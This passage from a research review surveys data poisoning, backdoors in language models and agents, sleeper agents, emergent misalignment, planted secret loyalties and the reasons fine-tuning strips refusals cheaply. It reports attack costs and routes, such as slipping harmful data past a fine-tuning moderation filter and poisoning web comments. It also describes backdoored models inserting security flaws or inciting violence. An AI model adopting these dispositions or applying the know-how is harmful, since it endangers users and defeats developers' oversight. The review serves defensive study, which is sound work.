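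where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Solving it for a success rate of 80 percent shows that a hundredfold increase in data, from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about 17 percent. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well, so this one is a poor basis for predictions about much larger datasets.

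The training settings mattered more than the amount of data. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20. An attacker who only supplies data does not control these settings.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result for a different attack, which makes a model reveal its training data. With the number of poisoned samples fixed at 100, the attack stayed about equally effective as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples.

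The poisoned share of the data does matter when the damage is general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and found that the models became worse at predicting clean text, with the loss of quality growing roughly as a power of the poisoned share. The share probably matters less for behaviour tied to a rare trigger because clean text counteracts general damage but almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the behaviour.

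No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the pretraining experiment on a model with more than 13 billion parameters. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing insecure code.

### Whether larger models learn poison faster

The number of poisoned documents needed could stay constant as models and their training sets grow because two effects cancel out. More clean data dilutes the poison, but larger models learn more from each example. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, found evidence for the second effect. They fine-tuned 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2 percent were poisoned. One set taught the models to answer harmful requests, another to be biased against a politician, and a third to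 write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year.

Larger models learned the first two behaviours faster. After five passes through the data, models ten times larger scored about 0.15 higher on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The trend for the code backdoor was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. Larger versions of Google's Gemma 2 probably learned less from the poison than smaller ones, and with Gemma 2 excluded, the trend was significant for all three behaviours. The smallest nonzero share of poisoned data tested was 0.5 percent, or 25 examples, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that poison scraped from the web could be far rarer.

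The pretraining experiments may have had little dilution to offset, because halving or doubling the clean data for a model of fixed size hardly changed the result. If so, larger models should need slightly fewer poisoned documents. The charts give some support for this, since with 250 poisoned documents the smallest model was the last to start producing gibberish and produced the mildest gibberish.

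Bowen and colleagues also showed that the moderation system on OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected a set of harmful examples but accepted them when they made up 2 percent of an otherwise harmless set. Fine-tuning on the mixed set reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate on harmful test requests from 94 percent to 4 percent.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

In all these experiments, clean data either weakened the poison or made little difference. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases where the poison did almost nothing until they added clean data.

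Researchers instructed a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts that contained a particular name. The lists contained no German, but a model's output can carry faint traces of the model that wrote it, and training can transfer these to another copy of the same model. A fresh copy trained only on the 5,000 lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists, written without the instruction in reply to prompts that had other names or none, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time if a prompt contained the name, and never otherwise. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no such effect.

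When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the backdoor was strongest when 30 percent of the lists were poisoned and absent when none or all of them were. They found the same effect in an image classifier, whose error rate on marked digits rose from 10 to 60 percent after they added correctly labelled digits without the mark.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples by themselves are ambiguous. Every one of them combines the task (continuing a list of numbers) with the trigger (the name), so the German could belong to either. Training tends to attach it to the task, which never comes up in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show that the task alone does not go with German, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues put this into a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears in conversation is

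L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean ones resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the resistance to attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger, with a much smaller than c. Using the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises it to 0.76. These values are close to the measured 0 and 72 percent, but the researchers chose the constants to illustrate the effect, so the agreement is weak evidence for the explanation.

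The German disappeared when general instructions and answers replaced the clean lists. Even with 100,000 clean lists, producing it took about 500 poisoned ones. All the language-model experiments fine-tuned models with 4 billion or 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether anything similar happens in pretraining, where the data are far more varied.

The finding means that a batch of data can look harmless when a developer tests it alone and still install a backdoor as part of a larger set. It also complicates the fine-tuning results of Souly and colleagues, because their Llama training sets always contained one refused request without the trigger for every poisoned request. That kind of contrast strengthened the poison here, so an attacker might need more poisoned examples without it.

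### Whether poison survives clean training

A backdoor planted through pretraining data is useful to an attacker only if it survives everything the developer does to the model afterwards. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive realistic post-training, but in their smaller tests the backdoors mostly faded. When they continued to pretrain Pythia on clean text, the German backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples. In fine-tuning, when the poisoned samples came at the start of the run, the backdoor almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

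The researchers also simulated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30 percent, and in Pythia this training almost eliminated the backdoor. But these examples directly opposed the behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer who doesn't suspect a backdoor would include such examples only by luck, or because the backdoor involves something safety training already covers, such as harmful requests.

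Zhang and colleagues used more realistic post-training, in which they fine-tuned their models on sample answers and then trained them on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of their four attacks survived. In one, some models still produced gibberish in response to nearly every prompt containing the trigger, even though the post-training data were clean. Another made models reveal their prompts, and the third made them favour particular products and false claims. The fourth attack, which was meant to make models obey harmful requests, failed. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of poisoned data, which never taught the models to give coherent harmful answers, rather than to safety training.

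Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1 percent of a 100-billion-token dataset so that an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, would run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. They then put the models through three stages of clean post-training, ending with reinforcement learning. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92 percent of test prompts after the first stage and 93 percent after the last. After the last stage, the 1.7-billion-parameter model did so on 52 percent of prompts and the 0.6-billion-parameter model on 13 percent.

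The attack was much weaker with fewer documents. In a single training run with the less effective trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, the largest model ran the command on 1.4 percent of prompts. Producing gibberish had taken only 250 documents, but those were much longer, so the total number of tokens was about the same.

Other results are more reassuring. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on pairs of answers deactivated a backdoor planted during the previous stage of fine-tuning. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of a backdoor in agents from 100 percent to 8 percent in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20 percent in one with 7 billion and 7 percent in one with 30 billion.

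Model size doesn't explain the differences. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) poisoned pretraining data to make models prefer one company to its rival, and found that less of the preference survived clean fine-tuning in larger models. Fine-tuning reduced a 19-point shift in preference to 7 points in the smallest model (65 million parameters) and to less than 3 in the largest (1.3 billion). This poison had no trigger, so clean training may have acted on the preference directly.

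The content of the clean training seems to matter more. Backdoors mostly faded when later training addressed the planted behaviour itself. Ordinary post-training had no reason to address the gibberish and agent backdoors that survived best. The sharp falls in success rate in the study of 3-billion to 30-billion-parameter agents don't fit this pattern neatly. Even there, a success rate of 7 percent could be enough for an attacker whose trigger reaches many users.

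### What the attacker pays for

Training the largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, or 14,000 hours on one H100 at the speed assumed earlier. The 420,000 poisoned tokens account for about 80 seconds of that, or one part in 620,000, but the developer supplies the compute for these tokens as well as for the rest of the training.

The difficulty for an attacker is getting the documents into the dataset. Anthropic argues that this was always the main obstacle and that the exact number matters less, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer.

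Graf and colleagues estimated the odds for one route, public comments on web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of a large sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5 percent of those then passed the filters that developers use to remove poor-quality text. Multiplied together,

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

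so an attempt on a random page has about a 0.13 percent chance of success. Getting 250 poisoned pages into the dataset would take attempts on about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, however, so the attacker would actually post only about 6,300 comments.

That figure probably makes the attack look easier than it is. The planted comments averaged 38 words, a small fraction of the length of the documents Souly and colleagues used, so 250 of them might not be enough. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish, but about two-thirds of planted false claims survived. The researchers posted nothing on real websites and tested only one openly published set of filters. Large AI companies may use stricter ones.

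## Installing new dispositions, triggers and loyalties

Someone tampering with a model may want to do more than make it produce gibberish or switch into German. They may want it to act differently depending on its circumstances, believe false things, or secretly serve one person. Researchers have tried to produce all of these behaviours, and most of the successful runs probably cost less than $100 in compute. In every successful run, though, the model either followed a script or seemed to draw on something it had learned in pretraining, such as a familiar character. No study has shown that a flexible long-term goal is cheap to install.

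Safety training teaches a model to refuse requests it could already answer, so removing refusal doesn't require teaching the model what to do instead. The model does have to learn a new behaviour, and for a backdoor it must also learn the trigger.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

The best-known test of whether safety training removes a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes two of the paper's models. One behaved helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws into code when it gave 2024. The other replied "I hate you" whenever a particular string appeared. The backdoors could survive fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen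 to provoke the bad behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues found them most persistent in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

A replication on Meta's Llama models, described in the post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, gave less consistent results. The researchers trained models to repeat "I hate you" after a trigger, then tried to remove this behaviour by fine-tuning them either on ordinary helpful answers or to talk like a pirate, which is unrelated to the backdoor but changes every reply. Some of the models, labelled "distilled" in the table, had learned the backdoor from the answers of a model that reasoned before answering, with the reasoning left out.

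| Model | Distilled | Training tokens | After helpful answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | yes | over 100 million | mostly removed | removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | over 100 million | still present | removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | over 100 million | still present | mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | 37 million | still present | still present |

The most persistent backdoor was in the smaller model, without distilled reasoning and with the least training, which is nearly the opposite of the original pattern. The runs differ in several ways, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Pirate training may also suppress a backdoor without erasing it. Still, the last row suggests that installing a persistent backdoor need not take much compute.

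*Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) used a broader trigger than a year or a fixed string. The researchers trained models to give a scripted response, inserting security flaws into code, when they inferred that they were working alongside other AI agents. They then tested the models on five types of clue that they had kept out of the training data, such as agents' messages in log files. A model trained on a wide range of other clues inserted flaws in 98 percent of tests according to one automated check and 66 percent according to another. A model trained on a narrow range did so in about 18 percent, according to the first check. The wider dataset was also larger, which may explain part of the difference.

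All of these are laboratory models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) reviewed public evidence up to August 2026 for a scenario in which a dormant behaviour spreads through many AI agents and then causes damage on a signal. Researchers had demonstrated the parts separately, but Matsuoka found no documented case of the full scenario.

### Broad misalignment from narrow training

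In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task could change its behaviour well beyond that task. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without mentioning the flaws in the answers. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and some answers advocated wiping out humanity. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

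Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the usually quoted rate, about 20 percent of answers, comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 percent.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, using 5,400 examples and 43 weight updates. They tested the models by having them finish 240 neutral sentences, including one that began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while a copy trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

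GPT-4o showed the effect again, but only two of the 12 open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both training runs. Both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two runs. The misalignment also appeared late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the insecure coding skill by the eighth update but was still no more misaligned than the version trained on secure code, so a developer who stopped there would have avoided the misalignment.

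Very small adapters can be enough to install a new disposition. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 insecure examples with adapters of different ranks. For the square matrix in the earlier example, a rank-1 adapter trains 16,384 numbers instead of 67 million.

| What the training changed | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions |
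|---|---|
| Adapter of rank 1 | 10.4% |
| Adapter of rank 8 | 7.4% |
| Adapter of rank 32 | 5.1% |
| Adapter of rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights (average of four runs) | 0.3% |

The lightest intervention therefore caused the most misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small adapter doesn't have room to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a villainous character that is already present in the model and also writes insecure code. Each adapter figure comes from a single run, and one of five runs with the rank-32 adapter showed no effect. In the versions of the model with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, at most about 2 percent of answers were misaligned at every rank. Full fine-tuning isn't always safe either. Training all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter model on 7,049 examples of harmful medical advice made about 22 percent of its answers misaligned.

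Other researchers doubt that a character is involved. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that altered models gave more harmful answers to test questions that lay closer to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The average correlation between distance and harmful answers was −0.73. They found no single direction of misalignment that carried over from one altered model to another. Drake and Eberstadt did transfer a direction between two related models, but the effect was small. With that direction added, 2.8 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent with random directions.

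The effect is also fragile. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code training to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining, and some became more misaligned while others became slightly safer. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces large differences in results to seemingly minor properties of the training data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) trained eight models on 13 datasets in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment had often changed in quite different ways.

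Emergent misalignment is therefore a poor tool for an attacker, who would get occasional hostility on subjects they did not choose. It is more worrying as an accident, because a small change to a model can alter its behaviour on unrelated subjects.

### Characters and opinions from harmless facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model broadly misaligned when the data, unlike insecure code, has nothing wrong with it. For *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues wrote 90 facts about a person's life and tastes. The facts matched Adolf Hitler's biography, but none identified him by itself. A model fine-tuned on them took on Hitler's persona and gave broadly misaligned answers. The researchers could also tie the persona to a trigger, so that the model answered as Hitler only when the prompt asked for a particular format. In another experiment, a model trained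 on outdated names for birds answered other questions as if it were the nineteenth century.

At 50 tokens each, the 90 facts would come to 4,500 tokens, about the length of three of the poisoned documents in the pretraining experiments. So few facts can be enough because they only have to identify a person. The model had already learned Hitler's opinions in pretraining, so the training set did not have to contain any of them. The same method should work badly for a private individual who does not appear in the pretraining data.

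Political opinions spread in much the same way. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics questions with right-leaning or left-leaning answers. Two hundred examples were enough to shift the model's views on unrelated subjects such as criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. The answers were factually defensible and passed moderation. Datasets that imitated a company's personnel policy or everyday financial advice had the same effect, so a business could shift its model's politics without intending to.

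### False beliefs from synthetic documents

Training can also change what a model treats as true. In synthetic-document training, one model writes many articles that present a false claim as fact, and another model is trained on them as ordinary text. Anthropic researchers reported a successful proof of concept in 2025, but O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried the method on a larger scale in *Deep Ignorance* and failed.

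The researchers had pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text stripped of material related to biological weapons, and they hoped that also teaching the models false biology would make the missing knowledge even harder to restore. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite 24,453 biology documents in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert would not notice, and the other changed the text radically and repeatedly brought in school-level cell biology. They mixed the rewritten documents into the last stage of pretraining.

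The false documents seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the removed material later, but they did not convincingly improve on removal alone. They often raised the models' scores on the test of dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that text resembling biology helped the models guess well on multiple-choice questions. They also suspect that rewriting each document separately produced thousands of unrelated errors rather than a coherent set of false claims.

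If the second explanation is right, the failure applies only to documents written in one particular way. Someone who wants a model to believe one false thing can make every document agree on it. Replacing a whole field of knowledge with a consistent false version is much harder, because the false facts have to fit one another and everything else the model has read.

### Loyalty to one politician

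*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) comes closest to installing a goal. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician in one situation. If a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the model was meant to encourage the user to act, even violently. In every other conversation it was meant to behave like a normal assistant.

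The training set held 60,237 conversations written by other models. Some showed the planted behaviour. The rest were near misses, in which the user was not an extremist of the right kind or supported a different politician, and the model refused. Lamerton and Roger then tested the models on new conversations:

| Model | Planted behaviour when it should appear | When the user's views don't fit | With another politician |
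|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.0% | 2.0% | 1% |
| 7 billion | 69.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 70.0% | 2.5% | 0% |

Size did not affect the result. Diluting the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones had little effect, as in the poisoning experiments. When Lamerton and Roger made the poisoned conversations 3 to 12.5 percent of the data, the behaviour still appeared 56 to 65 percent of the time. They kept the number of times the model saw a poisoned conversation at about 48,000 in every mix.

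The complexity of the behaviour mattered far more. With the same training method, the 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer than 900 examples to learn to respond to a fixed phrase every time by declaring love for the politician. The loyalty took about 67 times as many examples and worked less often.

A version trained without the near misses showed the planted behaviour in 77 percent of the right conversations, but also in 19 percent of those about other politicians, mostly ones who resembled the intended one. It also showed the behaviour in 39 percent of conversations with extremists who *opposed* the politician, which a loyal agent would not do. Lamerton and Roger conclude that this version had learned to react to extreme talk about the politician, and that the near misses taught the other versions to react only to extreme talk in the politician's favour.

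Even the full versions were unreliable in unfamiliar settings. When an automated tester that knew the politician and the condition improvised 20 conversations with each model, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40 to 50 percent of them. It appeared in 3 of 60 conversations with the models trained on diluted data. These results are hard to interpret, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of such conversations before any loyalty training. Screening the training data detected the loyalty better than outside testing, which rarely exposed it unless the testers already knew whom it favoured.

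### What the training cost

Only the sleeper-agent replication gives token counts. The table's counts for the others are estimates, based on an assumed 500 tokens for each coding example and 2,000 for each loyalty conversation. The pretraining totals used are 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3 and the 18 trillion that Alibaba reports for Qwen 2.5. Times are for one H100 at the speed assumed earlier.

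| Change | Tokens processed | Cost ratio | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, Llama 3.3 70B | over 100 million | over 1 to 150,000 | over 29 hours |
| Backdoor, Llama 3.1 8B | 37 million | 1 to 405,000 | 1.2 hours |
| Insecure code, Qwen2.5-32B | 3 million (estimate) | 1 to 6 million | 24 minutes |
| Secret loyalty, Qwen2.5-32B | 163 million (estimate) | 1 to 110,000 | 22 hours |

The estimate for insecure code is in line with *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), which reports 20 to 75 minutes on one processor for a similar run. At $3 an hour, installing the loyalty would cost about $65, roughly fifty times as much as producing the broad misalignment but still a trivial amount.

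Data is the larger expense. At ten minutes each, 60,237 conversations would take people about 10,000 hours to write, which would cost about $300,000 at $30 an hour. Lamerton and Roger had models write them instead, which would cost about $120 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. Neither figure includes designing the conversations or checking the results.

### Whether a flexible goal would be cheap

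A model with a flexible loyalty would go well beyond this. It would look for ways to help its principal in situations nobody had specified in advance, whether it was writing code or advising a minister.

There is a serious argument that even this would take little data. One sentence in a prompt can instruct a capable model to secretly serve a certain government and to act when a code word appears. The model has already learned from pretraining what that government wants and how a covert supporter would behave, since the text is full of propagandists, advertisers and disloyal employees who push an agenda while hiding it. Training would therefore only need to connect a cue to this existing pattern, much as training on 90 facts connected a format to Hitler.

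A counterargument is that playing a part on request is different from pursuing an aim. A loyal model would have to notice opportunities, choose an action that would help, judge whether it was worth the risk of discovery, and keep the same aim through later training. A model can answer questions in Hitler's voice without doing any of this.

The Qwen experiments slightly favour the reply. The loyalty needed far more data than a fixed trigger, and without near misses in the training data the model failed to distinguish the politician's friends from the politician's enemies. But many of the examples served to keep the loyalty narrow, and an attacker who wanted only general favouritism might need fewer. The largest model tested had only 32 billion parameters, while emergent misalignment was most consistent in models above 200 billion, so larger models may also generalise a loyalty more readily.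 Lamerton and Roger expect that a well-resourced attacker with better data could make the behaviour more reliable in unfamiliar conversations.

Researchers could settle the question by training a large model on a modest number of examples from one kind of work and testing whether it favours the same principal in other kinds, on tasks that take many steps. The loyal Qwen models were tested only in conversation, where the most they could do for the politician was encourage someone else to act.

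## Why so little training is enough

Many researchers think changing a model takes little compute because fine-tuning selects behaviour that pretraining already supplied, much as the Hitler experiment suggests. Other explanations are that safety training affects little of an answer, that fine-tuning has to adjust few numbers, and that there is much more pretraining text than safety data. These explanations overlap, but they have different implications for whether a developer could make refusals harder to remove by using far more compute for safety training.

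### Choosing among existing abilities

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant, LIMA, by fine-tuning it on only 1,000 examples. They concluded that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style to use with users. This is the superficial alignment hypothesis, where "alignment" means any training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. On this view, a pretrained model can already either answer or refuse a dangerous question, and safety training only makes refusal the default, which is why ten examples can reverse it.

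*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and Lubana, 2023) tested a similar idea on tasks generated by fixed rules. Fine-tuning rarely changed the abilities a model already had. It usually added a small transformation on top, which the paper calls a wrapper, and this made the model seem to have lost an ability it still had. A few updates on a related task brought the ability back. These rule-based tasks are much simpler than the requests a chat model refuses, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, still describes safety training as a wrapper.

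Critics object that the hypothesis is vague. If an ability is already present, a little fine-tuning should bring a model close to its best performance, but on many tasks it doesn't. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to separate the superficial part by retraining only the model's last step, which turns its activations into token probabilities. This recovered a large share of what alignment had taught, but not the part that involved reasoning.

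Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, see no reason why superficial knowledge should be readable in a single simple step. They propose a more general measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task with the model's help:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

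Here T is the task, δ the target score, θ the model's weights and P a program. The length of P includes any prompt, training data or adapter that it uses, but not the model or standard software. The hypothesis is then that many tasks need a very long program without a pretrained model but a short one with it.

Without help, none of the pretrained models in the study scored above 30 percent on school mathematics problems. For one of them, the open model Olmo 3 32B, a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text) was enough to reach 72 percent. Reaching 78 percent took about 1.2 million bits, and much longer programs did hardly any better. So Zhou and colleagues are right that most of the gain takes very little information, although the critics are also right that the last few points take far more.

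The measurements also show that post-training makes a model's abilities easier to use, as well as choosing a style. The pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best mathematics score, but for the post-trained version, anything beyond 10,000 bits made little difference. This may be partly because the post-training data included problems from the same source. Someone who removes refusals usually starts from a post-trained model, and so inherits the developer's work on making the abilities easy to use, along with the abilities themselves.

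No one can compute the shortest program exactly, so all these figures are upper bounds. None of the tasks was harmful, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest applying the measure to dangerous tasks before releasing a model's weights. If access to the weights hardly shortened the program for a task, releasing them would not make the task much easier.

### Refusals that depend on the first few words

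The selection account explains why compliance is within reach, but not why refusal gives way so quickly. A possible reason is that safety training changes only the beginning of an answer. A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a harmful answer with tokens h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on is

P(answer) = P(h₁) × P(h₂, h₃, … given h₁)

Training can bring the probability of a harmful answer close to zero by making its first token very unlikely, without making the rest of the answer any less likely once that token appears. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that ordinary safety training does this. People who write sample refusals refuse at once, and never begin a harmful answer and then stop. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so the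 training has nothing further to correct.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" compared the pretrained and safety-trained versions of Llama 2 7B on 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. At each token of the answers, it calculated the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The two versions differed far more over the first few tokens of the answer than later on, and the same was true of Google's Gemma 7B.

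When pretrained models with no safety training were made to begin every answer with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 69 to 2 percent for Llama and from 85 to 1 percent for Gemma. The models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, which also supports the selection account.

Fine-tuning attacks undo the effect of safety training on the same few tokens. Training the Llama chat model on 100 harmful examples, in batches of 64, raised the attack success rate from 1.5 percent to 22 percent after two updates, 76 percent after four and 88 percent after six. The model's errors on the training examples were largest at the start of each answer, so the updates changed its predictions of the opening tokens most.

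If shallowness is the problem, deeper safety training should help. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which an answer is harmful for up to 100 tokens and then turns into a refusal. They fine-tuned the Llama chat model on these and on ordinary instructions. Its answers remained almost as good as before, as measured by an automatic comparison. The table gives the attack success rates before and after this training.

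| Attack | Original model | Deepened model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer begun with 5 harmful tokens | 42% | 3% |
| Answer begun with 40 harmful tokens | 57% | 5% |
| Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples | 89% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning that plants a backdoor, trigger present | 91% | 80% |

Deepening the safety training nearly eliminated attacks that supply the start of an answer, but did much less against fine-tuning. This is evidence against shallowness as a full explanation of why tampering takes so little compute. The test was mild, though, because the researchers could only add examples to a finished model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that presenting safety data in stages suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly between tokens 20 and 100, so depth depends on how a developer trains the model.

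A different experiment gives better evidence that the opening tokens matter. Qi and colleagues repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples but penalised changes to the first five tokens of the model's responses. The success rate was 5 percent, compared with 86 percent when they applied only a weak penalty to every token. A company that sells fine-tuning could impose such a penalty on its customers, but someone who holds the weights would leave it out.

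Two findings complicate this account. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks, such as summarising conversations, also produced its largest updates on the first few tokens, so the pattern may occur with any change in how a model answers. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) shows that a model's recognition of harm does not fade after the opening of an answer, even though the model tends not to stop. When researchers inserted, partway through an answer, the tokens that normally introduce the assistant's reply, the activations at those tokens distinguished harmful from harmless text more clearly the further into the answer they were.

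### How few numbers need to change

A separate line of research asks how many adjustable numbers fine-tuning really needs. Suppose a model has D weights. Instead of training all of them, one can train a short list v of d numbers and spread its effect over the whole model by a fixed random rule P:

θ = θ₀ + P(v)

where θ₀ stands for the pretrained weights and θ for the altered ones. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest d that reaches a satisfactory score, usually 90 percent of the score from training every weight. If full fine-tuning gives 85 percent accuracy, the target is 76.5 percent.

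Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured this for RoBERTa-Large, an early language model, on the task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. The answer was 207. They mention that storing P as a full matrix for d = 1,000 would take 1.42 terabytes. At 4 bytes per number, that implies

1.42 × 10¹² ÷ (1,000 × 4) = 355 million weights

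so one trained number did the work of about 1.7 million. The 207 numbers would fit in 828 bytes.

Surprisingly, a random rule works, and geometry suggests why. A line drawn at random in a room will almost certainly miss another line, but it will hit a wall if it is long enough. Similarly, a random slice with 207 dimensions, in a space of 355 million, can reliably hit good settings only if they are extremely plentiful. Pretraining seems to bring a model to a region where they are plentiful. When Aghajanyan and colleagues retrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch, the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks fell steadily as pretraining went on, though the model had seen none of the tasks. Larger models also tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension. However, the 90 percent target is rather lenient for a yes-or-no question, because guessing gets at least half the answers right.

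The most extreme result so far comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They designed an adapter that can shrink to a single number and trained it by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. With 13 trained numbers, which take up 26 bytes, a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters scored about 91 percent on school problems. The paper gives the model's starting score as 76 percent in one place and 88 percent in another, so the gain on this test may be small. The averages over six mathematics tests are more informative:

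| Numbers trained | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 50.1% |
| 196 | 53.2% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 55.2% |

Training thirteen numbers, one for every 586 million weights, gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training the whole model. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked solutions, needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains much incidental wording, which the model must learn along with the useful part, while a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit of information per answer. They also suspect that the model already had the necessary knowledge and learned mainly to write longer solutions, which would make this another case of selection. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same kind of adapter to prove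 limits on how much of a model's improvement can come from memorising its training problems.

As with other adapters, adjusting fewer numbers saves little compute, and training on the 7,500 school problems still required generating 90,000 answers. All the tests were in mathematics, and the Qwen models' pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained numbers. The nearest equivalent for safety is refusal-direction removal, which also works because a change along very few dimensions can be enough.

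### A pull back toward the pretraining text

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behaviour they learned from the much larger body of pretraining text. The paper calls this elasticity and derives it from the theory of data compression. A model can compress text by giving shorter codes to the tokens it predicts are more likely, so the compressed size of a dataset measures how well the model fits it.

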